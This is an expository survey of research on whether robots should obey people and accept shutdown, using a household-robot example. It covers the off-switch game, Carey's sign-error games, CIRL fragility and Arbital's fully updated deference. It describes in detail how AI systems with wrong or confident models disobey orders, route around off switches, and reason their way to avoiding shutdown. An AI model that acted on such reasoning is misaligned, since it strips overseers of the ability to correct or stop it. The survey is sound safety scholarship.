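So far the robot has learned from Ruth's own actions. If she also gives it orders, it can carry out each one, or it can treat the order as evidence of what she wants and then do whatever it expects to be best for her. Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017) compared these two responses in *Should Robots be Obedient?* and found that a robot with a correct model should sometimes disobey, but that a robot whose model lacks something the person cares about may do worse than one that always obeys.

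### The supervision game

Their model is a supervision POMDP (a partially observable Markov decision process, the standard model of acting without full information). At each step the person orders an action, and the robot sees the order and then chooses its own action. The shared reward is θ · φ(a), where φ(a) is the vector of action a's features and θ is the vector of weights the person puts on them. Her orders follow the Boltzmann formula, and she doesn't adapt them to what the robot has done. Most of the results concern a simplified game in which the robot's actions don't affect which situations come up later, so it has nothing to gain from experimenting.

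Milli and colleagues measure two things. Obedience is the probability that the robot does what the person ordered. The autonomy advantage, Δ, is how much more reward the robot earns on average than it would have earned by obeying:

Δ = E[R(robot's action) − R(ordered action)]

A robot that follows every order has an obedience of 1 and an advantage of 0, so a robot can only have a positive advantage if it sometimes disobeys.

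Suppose Ruth orders either single glasses or a tray each evening. The trip is worth 1 if it suits her θ and 0 if it doesn't, and with β = 1, 73% of her orders suit her θ. A robot that knows her β and starts with even odds on *care* and *speed* will choose whichever option she has ordered more often so far, counting her latest order.

| Orders so far | Chance that it obeys the latest order | Autonomy advantage |
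|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 0 |
| 3 | 80% | 0.09 |
| 5 | 76% | 0.14 |
| Very many | 73% | 0.27 |

By the end the robot obeys only the orders that suit her. Milli and colleagues proved that this happens in general. If the robot's estimate of θ converges to the truth, its advantage converges to the largest possible, and its obedience converges to the probability that the person's order is the best available.

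### Why disobedience pays when the model is right

Write h for everything the robot has observed, including the latest order o. The best robot picks the action a* with the highest expected reward given h. Since it could also have picked o,

E[R(a*) | h] ≥ E[R(o) | h]

Averaging over everything the robot might observe gives Δ ≥ 0. Because the reward is a weighted sum, the expected reward of an action a is E[θ | h] · φ(a), so the robot needs only the posterior mean of θ to compute it.

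This robot obeys every order only if the person is perfectly rational. Her latest order is then the best action under every θ the robot still considers possible, so it is also best for the average of those θ. If she sometimes makes mistakes, and the robot's prior gives the true θ some weight, the robot eventually learns θ well enough to recognise mistaken orders and stops carrying them out.

Milli and colleagues also simulated the game with a robot that estimates θ with less computation. In each run they drew ten weights from a standard normal distribution, and at every step they drew ten features for each of ten actions from the same distribution. They define β inversely, so the value of 2 in their simulations is 0.5 in the convention used here. Over 100 orders, the robot's advantage rose towards the maximum while its obedience fell towards the share of orders that were optimal. They then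 varied β over values equivalent to 1, 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1. With a less rational person, the robot could eventually gain more but took longer to do so, because her orders were also worse evidence of θ.

The settings allow a rough estimate of how much a robot that knew θ would gain over one that followed orders. The best of the ten actions is worth about 4.7 on average. With β = 0.5, the person's orders are worth about 3.2, so the robot would gain about 1.5 per order. With β = 0.1, her orders are worth about 0.9 and it would gain about 3.9.

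The inequality behind these results uses the robot's own probabilities, so the guarantee requires a correct posterior, as Carey (2017) points out in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*. A robot with a wrong posterior still expects its disobedience to do no harm on average, because it calculates that expectation with the same wrong probabilities.

### Obeying the first order

Calculating a full posterior can take a great deal of computation in complex environments, so Milli and colleagues also consider simpler estimates. The most important is the maximum-likelihood estimate, the θ that gives the person's orders the highest probability, regardless of the prior. After a single order there is usually no such θ, because increasing the weights keeps raising that order's probability, which never reaches 1. The designer therefore has to cap the size of the weights.

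With a high enough cap, the maximum-likelihood robot obeys the first order whenever some θ would make that order the best action. Scaling such a θ up far enough gives the order a probability above one half. The maximum-likelihood estimate must give the order at least that probability, so the order is the most probable action. Under the Boltzmann formula, the most probable action also has the highest reward, so the robot carries out the order. Milli and colleagues infer that no robot that acts on an estimate of θ is more obedient to a first order than this one.

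A posterior-mean robot may disobey even a sensible first order if its prior is strong enough. Suppose only 20% of people want *care*, the robot knows this, and Ruth's first order is for a single glass. With β = 1, her order raises the probability of *care* only to 0.40, so the robot takes the tray. It would take the tray whatever she ordered first, which earns 0.80 on average, compared with 0.73 for obeying. The maximum-likelihood robot obeys, so it earns 0.07 less. But if half of people want *care* and the robot still assumes 20%, the posterior-mean robot earns only 0.50 on the first evening, while obeying still earns 0.73.

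### When the assumed β is wrong

A wrong β doesn't change what the maximum-likelihood robot does. In the Boltzmann formula, β and θ affect the probability of an order only through their product. Let θ̂ be the estimate under the true β, and θ̂′ the estimate under a wrong value β′. The same product fits the orders best in both cases, so

β′ · θ̂′ = β · θ̂, which gives θ̂′ = (β/β′) · θ̂

The two estimates differ only by a positive factor, which doesn't change which action is best.

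The proof works only if the robot can rescale all its weights. The robot that misjudged the rattling tray couldn't, because it already knew what a saved minute was worth to Ruth and could adjust only the penalty for rattling. A robot that had to learn both weights from houses of different sizes, with β five times too high, would learn 0.2 and 0.6 instead of 1 and 3. It would correctly avoid the tray in the bigger house, where the first robot went wrong.

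The posterior-mean robot is not protected in this way, because β determines how much weight it gives Ruth's orders relative to the prior. In the example where 20% of people want *care*, a robot that assumes β = 1 disobeys her order for a single glass, while one that assumes β = 5 becomes 97% sure that she wants *care* and obeys. Milli and colleagues suggest that designers may therefore prefer the maximum-likelihood robot, even though it is not optimal when the model is correct.

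Skalse and Abate's result on β extends this finding to tasks with many steps, but it assumes unlimited data, so it doesn't show how a robot with a prior behaves after a few orders.

### Extra features and missing features

Suppose Ruth can order a slow, medium or fast pace, with a = −2, 0 and 2. Her true reward is again 1·a − 2·m, where m is noise. The noise is average at a slow or medium pace but rises by 2 at a fast one, so the three paces are worth −2, 0 and −2 to her, and she orders the medium pace.

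A robot that only measures pace rates fast best if it gives pace a positive weight and slow best if the weight is negative. No weight makes medium the single best choice, so the robot disobeys her and she loses 2. Repeating the order every evening wouldn't change this. Milli and colleagues call an order undominated if some θ in Θ makes it the best action, and they prove that a robot acting on an estimate of θ never carries out a dominated order.

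Adding a feature can restore obedience even if the feature has nothing to do with what she wants. If the robot also records which tea towel is in use, and the towel happens to be different on medium evenings, it can wrongly attribute her order to a liking for that towel and so do what she asked. As it hears more orders with other towels, the weight it gives to towels shrinks towards zero.

In the simulations, Milli and colleagues gave the maximum-likelihood robot between 1 and 20 features, while the person always cared about ten. Robots with extra features were more obedient than a robot with the correct ten. Their advantage over simply following orders stayed positive and still converged to the maximum, because their hypotheses include the true θ, with zeros for the features that don't matter. Robots with missing features were less obedient than they should have been, and their advantage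 could be negative. Milli and colleagues conclude that designers should err on the side of too many features.

In these simulations, a robot that acts on inferred preferences needs about half of the ten features to do as well as an obedient one. The features are independent of each other, so a robot that lacks some of them still learns the right proportions between the weights of the rest. With enough orders, it picks the best action according to the features it has and gets an average result on the others. It then earns about 1.2 per order with one feature, 3.3 with five and 4.5 with nine, while an obedient robot earns about 3.2. The number of features needed depends on how good the person's orders are. With β = 0.1, one would be enough, while a perfectly rational person is always better off with an obedient robot unless the robot that infers her preferences makes the same choices she does.

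Real features are rarely independent. A missing feature does less harm than in the simulations while a correlation like the one between pace and noise holds. It can do more harm once the correlation ends, as it did when Ruth lined the sink with rubber. The simulations don't cover that change because they draw features from the same distribution throughout.

### Obeying ten orders and then checking

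Milli and colleagues propose a test that the robot can run before it starts to disobey. For the first ten orders, which they call a burn-in period, the robot does as the person says. For each order, it also calculates the maximum-likelihood θ from that order alone and checks whether this θ would have led it to do what she ordered. If the share of agreements is below 1 − ε, for some small ε, it obeys her from then on. Otherwise it acts on its estimate of θ from all her orders. If ε is less than 0.1, a single disagreement makes the robot obey her permanently.

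The test works because the maximum-likelihood robot obeys any undominated first order. If it disobeys, no θ in Θ could make the order best, which suggests a missing feature. The robot that only measures pace would fail the test as soon as Ruth ordered a medium pace. In the simulations, the test improved the performance of robots with missing features and didn't change that of robots with all the features. Milli and colleagues don't know of a similarly simple test for the posterior-mean robot, which may disobey a first order because of its prior.

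But the test can miss serious omissions, because it checks each order by itself and can't detect that no single θ explains all of them. The robot that thinks Ruth wants either quick or tidy, when she wants quiet, would pass every time. Each order for the quick way fits "wants quick" and each order for the tidy way fits "wants tidy". After the ten orders, the robot would start overruling her, although all her orders were right.

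The number of options also matters. With k features, a robot can find weights that make any one of k + 1 options the best, barring coincidences such as two options with identical features. A robot with one feature will therefore always pass the test if Ruth only ever chooses between two options. The simulations offered ten actions, so a robot with one feature could explain only the two actions at the extremes of that feature, and the test would probably catch it. A robot with nine features could explain all ten actions and would always pass, but this would hardly matter because nine features are enough for a large advantage.

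The advice to add features makes this problem worse. Milli and colleagues simulated missing features and extra features separately, but a real robot will probably have both. Suppose it has one of the person's ten features and nine irrelevant ones. It can explain any of the ten actions, so it passes the test every time. Yet after enough orders, it earns about 2 less reward per order than an obedient robot. The irrelevant features make it more obedient at first, but it stops obeying as it learns that they don't matter.

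The robot also runs the test only once. If Ruth has a baby a year later and begins to care about noise, a robot that passed in its first ten days won't check again. Milli and colleagues describe a gentler variant in which the robot obeys with a probability that falls towards zero, but this only delays the mistakes of a robot with a wrong model. Tests of how well the robot's hypotheses fit many observations together can detect some of the omissions that the one-time test misses.

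Carey objects more generally that a robot that checks for some kinds of error is still exposed to all the others. In his example, a person repeatedly orders a good action instead of a bad one, but the robot's software treats the two as the same action and always carries out the bad one. Because the robot sees her order the same action every time, it predicts her orders perfectly and passes the test. It then does the bad action indefinitely. If the good action was to shut down, it ignores every instruction to do so. Reverting to obedience wouldn't help, since the robot would carry out her orders using the same faulty list of actions. Carey concludes that shutdown should depend on a small separate module that engineers can verify, and supports this proposal with a series of shutdown games.

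Carey doesn't dispute the theorems, and Milli and colleagues recommend that robots err on the side of obedience for now. The two papers disagree about how much protection a designer can get by improving and testing the model. *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) describes a debate over whether it is a feature or a bug that such robots treat a shutdown command as evidence about reward. *Human Control* (2023) cites both papers to support the view that the guarantees for assistance games hold only in restricted circumstances.

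### Refusing orders to prevent harm

More recent work on disobedience mostly considers a robot that knows something about the world that the person doesn't. The usual example is a guide dog that refuses to step into traffic. *The Intelligent Disobedience Game* (Hornig and Mirsky, 2026) models a leader who proposes actions and a follower who carries them out or blocks them. Each action reaches the goal, causes harm, or does neither. The follower can tell which, but the leader can only tell whether an action reaches the goal. The follower earns 1 for blocking a harmful action and loses 1 for blocking any other.

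The follower's best strategy in a single round is to obey every harmless order and block every harmful one. It doesn't need to infer the leader's preferences or even earn a reward for reaching the goal, so an incomplete list of her possible goals can't mislead it. A wrong refusal also does less damage than in the supervision game, because the follower can only leave things as they are and can't substitute another action. Waiting could still be dangerous for the leader, but Hornig and Mirsky assume an environment that doesn't change.

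The game can lead to what Hornig and Mirsky call a safety trap, a set of situations from which no harmless action ever leads to the goal. In a trap, the leader can only propose useless or harmful actions, and the follower can forever collect a reward for each harmful one it blocks. Hornig and Mirsky argue that the leader can avoid such traps by insisting on actions that lead to the goal, if a safe path exists.

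The designer still has to define harm correctly, and the follower has to recognise it. Hornig and Mirsky acknowledge that a faulty follower could obey a harmful order. It could also refuse harmless orders, for the same reason as the robot without a feature for noise. Their model no longer assumes that the robot can learn everything the person wants, only that it knows what would hurt her. This assumption is easier to satisfy at a road crossing than in most of Ruth's kitchen, where whether a result is good or bad depends on her tastes.

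*Artificial Intelligent Disobedience* (Mirsky, 2025) proposes that a robot should first work out a person's immediate aim and her plan for achieving it, then check the plan against standing objectives such as her safety. If the plan conflicts with them, the robot can suggest an alternative or ask for clarification before it overrides her. The supervision game has no such intermediate options. If it did, a robot that couldn't make sense of Ruth's order for a medium pace could ask her about it, although it would still need a way to represent an answer about noise. Mirsky argues for studying such robots but doesn't test one.

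In *When Robots Say No* (2025), participants read short descriptions of unsafe commands and a robot's responses, then rated their trust in the robot from 1 to 7. The average rating was 2.84 for a robot that complied, 6.11 for one that refused out of concern about harm, and 6.20 for one that proposed a safer alternative. All the commands were unsafe, so the study can't show how people would respond to a robot that refuses a sensible order because it has misunderstood what they want. The paper also compared a trained agent with four simple rules in simulation. The agent had a lower ratio of justified refusals than three of the rules (0.78 against 0.86 to 0.91), but its simulated trust score was 0.98, while none of the rules scored above 0.52. Its training had rewarded trust directly, so the high score isn't good evidence that its refusals were right.

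## How model errors remove the reason to accept shutdown

A robot that treats Ruth's orders as evidence also treats an order to shut down as evidence, and people need that order most when something is wrong with the robot. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) shows when such a robot would leave its off switch alone.

### The off-switch game

The game has one round. The robot is considering an action worth U to the person. She knows U, but the robot has only a probability distribution over it. The robot can act at once, bypassing her (for example by disabling the switch), which yields U. It can switch itself off, which yields 0. Or it can announce the action and wait. She then either allows it, which yields U, or switches the robot off, which yields 0.

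Suppose she is rational, meaning that she allows the action exactly when U is at least 0. Waiting then earns the larger of U and 0, whatever U turns out to be. A robot that doesn't wait has to pick one option for all values of U, so it expects max(E[U], 0) at best. The incentive to defer is the difference:

Δ = E[max(U, 0)] − max(E[U], 0)

Compared with acting at once, waiting gains the losses she would prevent. Compared with switching off, it gains the benefits she would let through. The incentive is the smaller of these two gains:

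Δ = min{E[max(−U, 0)], E[max(U, 0)]}

Waiting is never worse in expectation than acting immediately or switching off. If the robot assigns positive probability to both U > 0 and U < 0, waiting is strictly better than either alternative, so it is the only optimal choice.

*Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (Neth, 2025) illustrates this with an example from Stuart Russell. An assistant thinks that booking a certain hotel is worth between −40 and 60 to its user, with every value equally likely. Booking at once is worth 10 on average. Asking first is worth 0.6 × 30, or 18, because there is a 60% chance that the user wants the hotel, and it is worth 30 on average if she does. If the range is instead −10 to 90, the assistant is 90% sure that she wants the hotel. Booking at once is then worth 40 and asking first is worth 40.5, so the assistant still asks but has very little reason to.

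If the person is rational, even a badly overconfident robot defers to her, as long as it gives some probability to being wrong. But it must also believe that her decision depends on U, the utility of its proposed action. If it expects her to switch it off at random, waiting for her decision has no advantage over the better of its other two options, acting immediately or switching itself off.

### When the person sometimes answers wrongly

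Hadfield-Menell and colleagues don't think a robot should always defer. Their example is that a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool shouldn't offer the toddler an off switch.

Suppose the household robot proposes to put Ruth's crystal in the dishwasher. This is worth +10 to her with probability p and −10 otherwise, and she gives the wrong answer 10% of the time. Acting at once is worth

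10p − 10(1 − p) = 20p − 10

If the robot waits, she correctly allows a good action 90% of the time and wrongly allows a bad one 10% of the time, so waiting is worth

0.9 · 10p − 0.1 · 10(1 − p) = 10p − 1

The last column of the table gives Ruth's average reward if such proposals are really good 60% of the time, whatever the robot believes.

| The robot's p | Value it expects from acting | Value it expects from waiting | What it does | Ruth's average reward if the true p is 0.6 |
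|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | −9 | −0.5 | Switches itself off | 0 |
| 0.6 | 2 | 5 | Waits | 5 |
| 0.9 | 8 | 8 | Either acts or waits | 2 or 5 |
| 0.99 | 9.8 | 8.9 | Acts | 2 |

The robot stops deferring when p is above 0.9, which is one minus the human's error rate. At p = 0.9, her refusal would lower the robot's probability that the action is good to 0.5. Above that, the robot would still think the action was probably good after she refused. At p = 0.99, it would still be 92% sure.

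If a robot's 0.99 confidence is accurate, it is right to act without asking, at least by the standard of expected reward. But if the true probability is 0.6, the robot expects to gain 0.9 by not asking when it actually lowers Ruth's expected reward by 3. This can happen even if the rest of its model is correct. The robot that assumed β = 5 was over 99% sure of what she wanted after a single trip, and the robot that lacked the hypothesis "wants quiet" became even surer the longer it watched. Overestimating her error rate has a similar effect. A robot that thinks she answers wrongly 30% of the time stops asking once its confidence exceeds 0.7.

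Higher stakes help only up to a point. If a bad outcome loses 100 units of utility instead of 10, the robot keeps asking until p reaches 0.989, so a robot with p = 0.99 still acts without asking. The higher stakes also help only if the robot knows that the crystal is worth 100.

A noisily rational Ruth would make fewer mistakes when more was at stake. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues analysed this case for a robot whose belief about U is a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ. In the convention used here for β (theirs is the inverse), the incentive to defer is

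Δ = σ² · β · E[π(1 − π)] − |μ| · P(correction)

Here π is the probability, given U, that she allows the action, and a correction is any decision she makes against the robot's best guess. The first term is the robot's gain from the connection between her decisions and U. The second is what it would lose if she overruled it equally often but at random. As the robot becomes more certain, σ shrinks and the first term disappears, but the second doesn't. With β = 1 and μ = 1, the robot defers only if σ is above about 1.4, which corresponds to a probability of at least about 24% that the action is bad.

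Even a small error rate can remove the assistant's reason to ask. In the hotel example with the range from −10 to 90, Neth supposes that the user's answer is misleading with probability ε, since she might be lying or the assistant might mishear her. Asking is then worth 40.5 − 41ε, while booking without asking is worth 40, so the assistant books without asking once ε exceeds about 1.2%. One can construct a similar case for any error rate above zero by making the assistant more confident.

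Neth also explains why this doesn't contradict the theorem that free information never hurts a Bayesian on average. Deferring gives the assistant information but takes away an option, because it can no longer hear "no" and book anyway. A robot can therefore have good reason to listen to people without having any reason to obey them. At an error rate of 2%, asking and obeying is worth 39.7. Asking and then deciding for itself is worth 40, the same as booking at once, because the assistant would book whatever she said.

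### A sign error in the reward

In these examples the robot always gave some probability to the action being bad. Carey considers robots that give this possibility zero probability because of a programming error. His games are versions of the supervision game in which the robot's formula for turning θ into a reward may be wrong.

The reward parameter θ is 0 or 1 with equal probability, and only the person knows which. She can order a safe action or a risky one. The true reward for the risky action is 2 − 52θ. In 10% of cases a programmer has got the sign wrong, and the robot maximises 2 + 52θ instead.

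| Formula | Safe action | Risky action, θ = 0 | Risky action, θ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | 1 | 2 | −50 |
| Reward with the sign error | 1 | 2 | 54 |

The robot doesn't know that its formula might be wrong. It assumes the person picks an action at random less than 1% of the time and otherwise orders the best one.

A robot with the right formula can learn θ from the person's order and earn 1.5 on average. A faulty robot takes the risky action whatever she orders, because its formula rates that action higher for both values of θ. It learns nothing from an order for the safe action, because its formula implies that only a random slip could produce one. In 5% of cases the formula is wrong and θ is 1, so she loses 50, which contributes −2.5 to the expected value of the game. No outcome is worth more than 2, so the other 95% of cases can add at most 1.9. The expected value is therefore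 negative whatever she does, and even with perfect orders it is −1.05.

Carey then adds an off switch. After the robot starts the risky action, but before it does any damage, the person can tell it to shut down. Shutting down is worth 0. The faulty robot expects either 2 or 54 from continuing, so it ignores her, and the actual expected value remains negative.

The robot may still be uncertain about θ, but this gives it no reason to accept shutdown, because it expects carrying on to be better for every value it considers possible. In the off-switch game, this means it assigns zero probability to U < 0. If it believed the person was perfectly rational, it would be indifferent between acting and waiting, because it would be sure she would approve. It prefers to act if it thinks there is any chance that she would shut it down by mistake.

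If the robot had considered both formulas, assigning 90% probability to the right one and 10% to the other, a single order for the safe action would have made it more than 99% sure that the risky action was worth −50. But the designer can only make this fix by anticipating the error. Carey argues that a robot would have to be uncertain about everything that could matter, and that reasoning over all possible worlds and reward functions is intractable. Designers would have to use approximations, which could also contain errors. He expects wrong priors and wrong discount rates to cause similar failures.

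Whether the person's expected value is negative depends on the numbers in the game. With perfect orders, it is zero when the sign is wrong about 6% of the time. The faulty robot refuses to stop regardless of that rate.

### A stop the robot can't overrule

An engineer could instead hard-code the robot to shut down whenever the person tells it to, whatever it believes about her reward. In Carey's game, she can then order the safe action first and a shutdown second. A robot with the right formula carries out her first order and earns 1. A faulty robot starts on the risky action and has to stop, which earns 0. The expected value is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0, or 0.9. (She could do better still by ordering the risky action when θ = 0 and using the stop only when θ = 1, for an average of 1.45.)

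The hard-coded stop works because the robot can't cause the damage without passing through a state in which the person can stop it. In the next variant, another route avoids that state. The faulty robot accounts for the fact that the person might use the stop, so it takes this route, and she again loses 50 in 5% of cases.

Carey tries two ways of changing the robot's rewards so that it won't avoid the switch. The simpler one gives the robot a reward of 100 for shutting down. Every robot then shuts itself down, including the ones with the right formula, so the person gets nothing.

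Utility indifference, a proposal by Stuart Armstrong, gives a robot that shuts down the reward it would have expected from carrying on, so it should have no reason to seek or avoid the shutdown switch. But in the version that Carey tests, this compensation applies only once the robot has reached the state with the switch. If going round that state lowers its reward by 0.01, the robot stays on the ordinary route and the person can stop it. If going round raises its reward by 0.01, perhaps because it can reuse the parts of the switch, the robot goes round.

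| Variant, with a hard-coded stop | What a faulty robot does | Expected value for the person |
|---|---|---|
| No way round the switch | Stops | 0.9 with the simple orders |
| A free way round | Avoids the switch | Negative |
| A reward of 100 for shutting down | Shuts itself down, as does a correct robot | 0 |
| Indifference, going round costs 0.01 | Stops | 0.9 with the simple orders |
| Indifference, going round earns 0.01 | Avoids the switch | Negative |

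A designer could raise the compensation for shutdown to match what the robot would get by avoiding it. The robot would then be indifferent between the two, so its choice would be undefined. Letting the person break ties doesn't solve this, because the robot would be indifferent whenever its actions affected the chance of shutdown. It would have to defer to the person every time, leaving no reason to give it any autonomy. Carey leaves the problem unsolved.

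Researchers call a system corrigible if it lets people correct it or switch it off. In an influential paper, Nate Soares and colleagues proposed that such a system should have an incentive to obey the switch, no incentive to prevent people from pressing it or to press it unprompted, and an incentive to build other systems only if they also obey shutdown commands. Carey's variants violate all of these requirements. They violate the last because bypassing the switch is equivalent to building a successor without one.

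Carey proposes a small verified module that must be able to override the rest of the system. The robot must also have no incentive to remove, damage or ignore the module, and should have a small incentive to keep it, even if its reward, prior and list of actions are all wrong. He thinks such a system is feasible but doesn't describe one. The result for the hard-coded stop supports only part of the proposal, by showing that an override can protect the person from a faulty reward. The variants with a way around the stop show that the override must also block every way of causing the damage.

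### Repeated rounds, human error and costly questions

*CIRL Corrigibility is Fragile* (Freedman and Gleave, 2022) shows that a robot can also fail to defer when its model is correct. The paper relaxes three assumptions of the off-switch game: that it lasts one round, that the person never makes mistakes and that asking questions carries no penalty.

In the repeated version of the game, the robot can propose one of several actions in each round, or do nothing and stay on. Suppose there are 100 rounds and two actions, worth −1 and 1. The robot proposes the bad action and the person tells it to shut off. In a single round, it would have no reason to refuse. But with 99 rounds left, it can do nothing this round and propose the other action in the next. Even if it thought that action had only a 10% chance of being worth 1, staying on would be worth 9.9 and shutting off would be worth 0.

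The person has only two replies, so refusing one proposal also means telling the robot to shut down for good. Freedman and Gleave add a third reply, "wait", which rejects the proposal but leaves the robot on. If she tells the robot to shut off when she could have said "wait", and it thinks she is rational, it concludes that none of its actions is worth taking and has no reason to stay on.

The repair fails if the person sometimes makes mistakes. Suppose the robot starts with even odds that the second action is worth 1 or −1, and the person wrongly says "shut off" instead of "wait" 10% of the time. After she tells it to shut off, the robot still gives the second action a 10% chance of being worth 1. It could stay on, ask about that action twice, and take it in the remaining 97 rounds if she approves both times. If each of her answers has a 10% chance of being wrong and the mistakes are independent,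 this plan has an expected value of about 7, compared with 0 for shutting off.

People are also more likely to err when the robot proposes long plans with many branches, which are hard to judge. Freedman and Gleave expect the robot to become more willing to disregard shutdown commands as its plans grow, and suggest that it ask only about small, immediate actions. A commenter in the discussion of *CIRL Corrigibility is Fragile* doubts that small actions are safe to judge, since nobody could foresee the effects of approving individual bits sent over the internet. A respondent concedes that choosing the right scale is an unsolved problem. "Make a paperclip" seems natural to a person, but "bend this piece of wire" and "run a paperclip factory" describe the same work at other scales.

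The designer could also make the robot believe that the person never errs. The robot would then defer whenever it had any doubt, even if the belief was false. But Freedman and Gleave point out that if the person approves a harmful plan by mistake, the robot will take her approval as proof that she wants the harm. Neth adds that a robot with such a naive view of people would do badly at many tasks, such as negotiation, so companies would be unlikely to use it for anything important.

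Asking before every small action takes up the person's time. Freedman and Gleave imagine a household robot that checks whether it should shut off before it picks up a mug, rinses a plate or touches a cushion. If each question carries a penalty, the best robot sometimes acts without asking. In the crystal example, a penalty of 1 per question has the same effect as an error rate of 10%. With both together, the robot waits only if p is between 0.2 and 0.8.

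Freedman and Gleave still think these failures are often mild. Their robots typically pause, gather more information or act cautiously, and rarely carry out the proposal the person has just rejected. They suggest treating corrigibility as a matter of degree and studying how far a robot can fall short of the strict definition and still be safe.

This is plausible for a robot that stays on to ask about something else, because it has accepted her judgement of the first action, but less plausible for a robot with a wrong model. Carey's faulty robot does what the person told it not to do, and loses 50. Gleave makes a related point in the discussion of *CIRL Corrigibility is Fragile*. If a robot is convinced that someone loves vanilla ice cream, her request for chocolate won't change its mind, because it can attribute the request to a bias against admitting her plain tastes. He thinks it is desirable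 for a robot to ask only when it is uncertain, provided its uncertainty is calibrated, meaning it is right about as often as it expects to be.

The commenter goes further and argues that misspecification matters more than irrationality. A person can make many kinds of mistakes without much harm if the robot models them exactly and its prior covers what she wants. The crystal example supports this, since Ruth's 10% error rate does her little harm if the robot's p is accurate, but an unfounded p of 0.99 makes her lose 3 on every proposal.

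### What the theorem guarantees

The theorem in *The Off-Switch Game* is about the robot's incentives in a single decision. If waiting carries no penalty and the robot knows that the person will approve exactly those actions that are worth at least 0 to her, it expects to do at least as well by waiting as by doing anything else. This holds even if the robot's estimate of U is inaccurate. But the theorem doesn't guarantee deference from a robot that allows for human error, or from one that is certain the action is good.

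Hadfield-Menell and colleagues left repeated decisions and misspecification to future work. They also noted that in their game the robot can learn about U only from whether the person presses the switch. A robot with another source of information might disable the switch, consult that source and decide for itself.

The person must also know at least as much as the robot about whether the action is a good idea. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) gives an example in which the person is perfectly rational and the robot's model is correct. She wants to delete some files. She knows whether her computer runs version 1 or version 2 of its operating system, and the robot knows whether its code is legacy or modern, but neither can tell the other. All four combinations are equally likely.

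| | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2 | −1 | +5 |

If the robot always asks, the human's best policy is to approve on version 2 and refuse on version 1, which is worth 1 on average. The pair does better if the robot runs legacy code without asking and asks only about modern code. This raises the average to 7/4, because it adds the +3 that she would have blocked.

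Garber and colleagues prove that the robot can always defer to the human without loss if its observations add nothing to the human's, or if it can tell the human everything it has observed. Otherwise, giving the human more information or the robot less can make the robot defer less often. Designers therefore can't count on partial transparency to make a robot more willing to accept shutdown.

*Human Control* gives sufficient conditions for an assistance-game robot to shut down whenever an attentive person would ask it to. Two of the conditions are that the person never requests an unnecessary shutdown and that the robot knows what she has observed. The first is a weaker form of the assumption that humans are rational.

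Neth also lists assumptions about the robot itself. The theorem requires the robot to maximise expected utility, but a designer might prefer one that gives extra weight to the worst case. Such a robot sometimes avoids free information because it also gives extra weight to the risk of being misled. The theorem also requires the robot to be certain that it will update by Bayes' rule. Exact updating is computationally intractable, so a real robot could only approximate it, and a robot that knows this may sometimes have good reason to refuse to learn.

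Neth's most important objection is that once the robot allows for mistaken or misleading answers, whether it defers depends on its prior. A correct prior is presumably as hard to specify as a correct reward. This undercuts the off-switch game's apparent advantage, which was that designers wouldn't have to specify what people want because the robot would defer to them anyway. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) proves that if people are boundedly rational, a robot will leave its switch alone only if it is uncertain about what they want, though uncertainty doesn't guarantee that it will. The paper leaves open whether designers can build priors that favour deference.

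Making a robot more uncertain than its evidence warrants makes it less useful. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues simulated a robot that receives a noisy signal of what a customer wants, and varied how uncertain the robot remained afterwards. The robot produced the most value when its uncertainty matched the correct Bayesian posterior. Uncertainty beyond that strengthened its incentive to wait but reduced the value it produced, and the loss was larger when it had more actions to choose from.

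## Deference after the robot has learned all it can

In the off-switch game, the robot defers because the person knows something about the reward that it doesn't. If it keeps watching her, it may eventually know it too. Arbital's *Problem of fully updated deference*, an article on a website of technical explanations, argues that uncertainty therefore can't make a capable AI defer for good. The argument has three steps:

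1. An AI that is unsure of its objective has a reason to let people correct it, because they know more about that objective than it does.
2. It can do better still by learning what they know and then acting on it.
3. Once it has learned all it can, it no longer has that reason to defer. If it can foresee this, it has a reason to avoid shutdown even now.

### Three possible rewards and six policies

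In Arbital's example, an AI assigns probability 1/3 to each of three utility functions, U₁, U₂ and U₃, which correspond to the hypotheses in Θ. No single outcome is nearly optimal for all three. The AI believes that its programmers know which function is right and would achieve a fairly good outcome under it if they were in control. It comes to favour U₁ and starts to act on it, then sees the programmers approach the shutdown button. It concludes that U₁ is wrong and assigns probability 1/2 to each of U₂ and U₃.

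The article gives the AI five policies and then adds a sixth. The values in the table are illustrative and based on the assumptions that the AI's best achievable outcome for one function is worth 1 under that function and 0 under the others, that no compromise averages more than 0.5, and that people would achieve 0.6.

| Policy | What the AI does | Value it expects |
|---|---|---|
| π₁ | Continues with U₁ | 0 |
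| π₂ | Switches to U₂ | 0.5 |
| π₃ | Switches to U₃ | 0.5 |
| π₄ | Optimises the average of U₂ and U₃ | 0.5 |
| π₅ | Shuts down and leaves people to it | 0.6 |
| π₆ | Avoids shutdown, learns more, then optimises | 0.9 |

Write u for the outcome of π₄, and v₂ and v₃ for what people would achieve if U₂ or U₃ were right. Among the first five policies, the AI prefers to shut down if

0.5 · U₂(u) + 0.5 · U₃(u) < 0.5 · U₂(v₂) + 0.5 · U₃(v₃)

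This can hold even if the AI thinks people are much worse at optimising than it is, because they would be working towards the right goal. Scott Alexander's Astral Codex Ten post *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) explains that wider uncertainty makes shutdown more attractive. If 100 functions are equally likely and have nothing in common, the AI's guess would achieve on average only 1% of the best outcome, so shutdown is better if people would achieve slightly more than that. But if a compromise is good under every function, the AI has less reason to shut down. Arbital gives the example of an AI that is unsure whether to make paperclips or staples. Filling the universe with half of each would probably score better on average than anything people would do.

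If the AI expects to identify the right function with probability 0.95 and to lose 0.05 in the process, the sixth policy, π₆, is worth 0.9 and shutdown is no longer the best choice. Wider uncertainty can make shutdown the best choice again only if it also makes the right function harder to identify.

Whether the AI prefers to stay on also depends on how long it expects to run. Suppose it earns nothing while it learns and 0.95 a day afterwards, while people would earn 0.6 a day without it. With 100 days ahead, it prefers to stay on if learning takes at most 36 days. With a million days ahead, it prefers to stay on even if learning takes 360,000 days.

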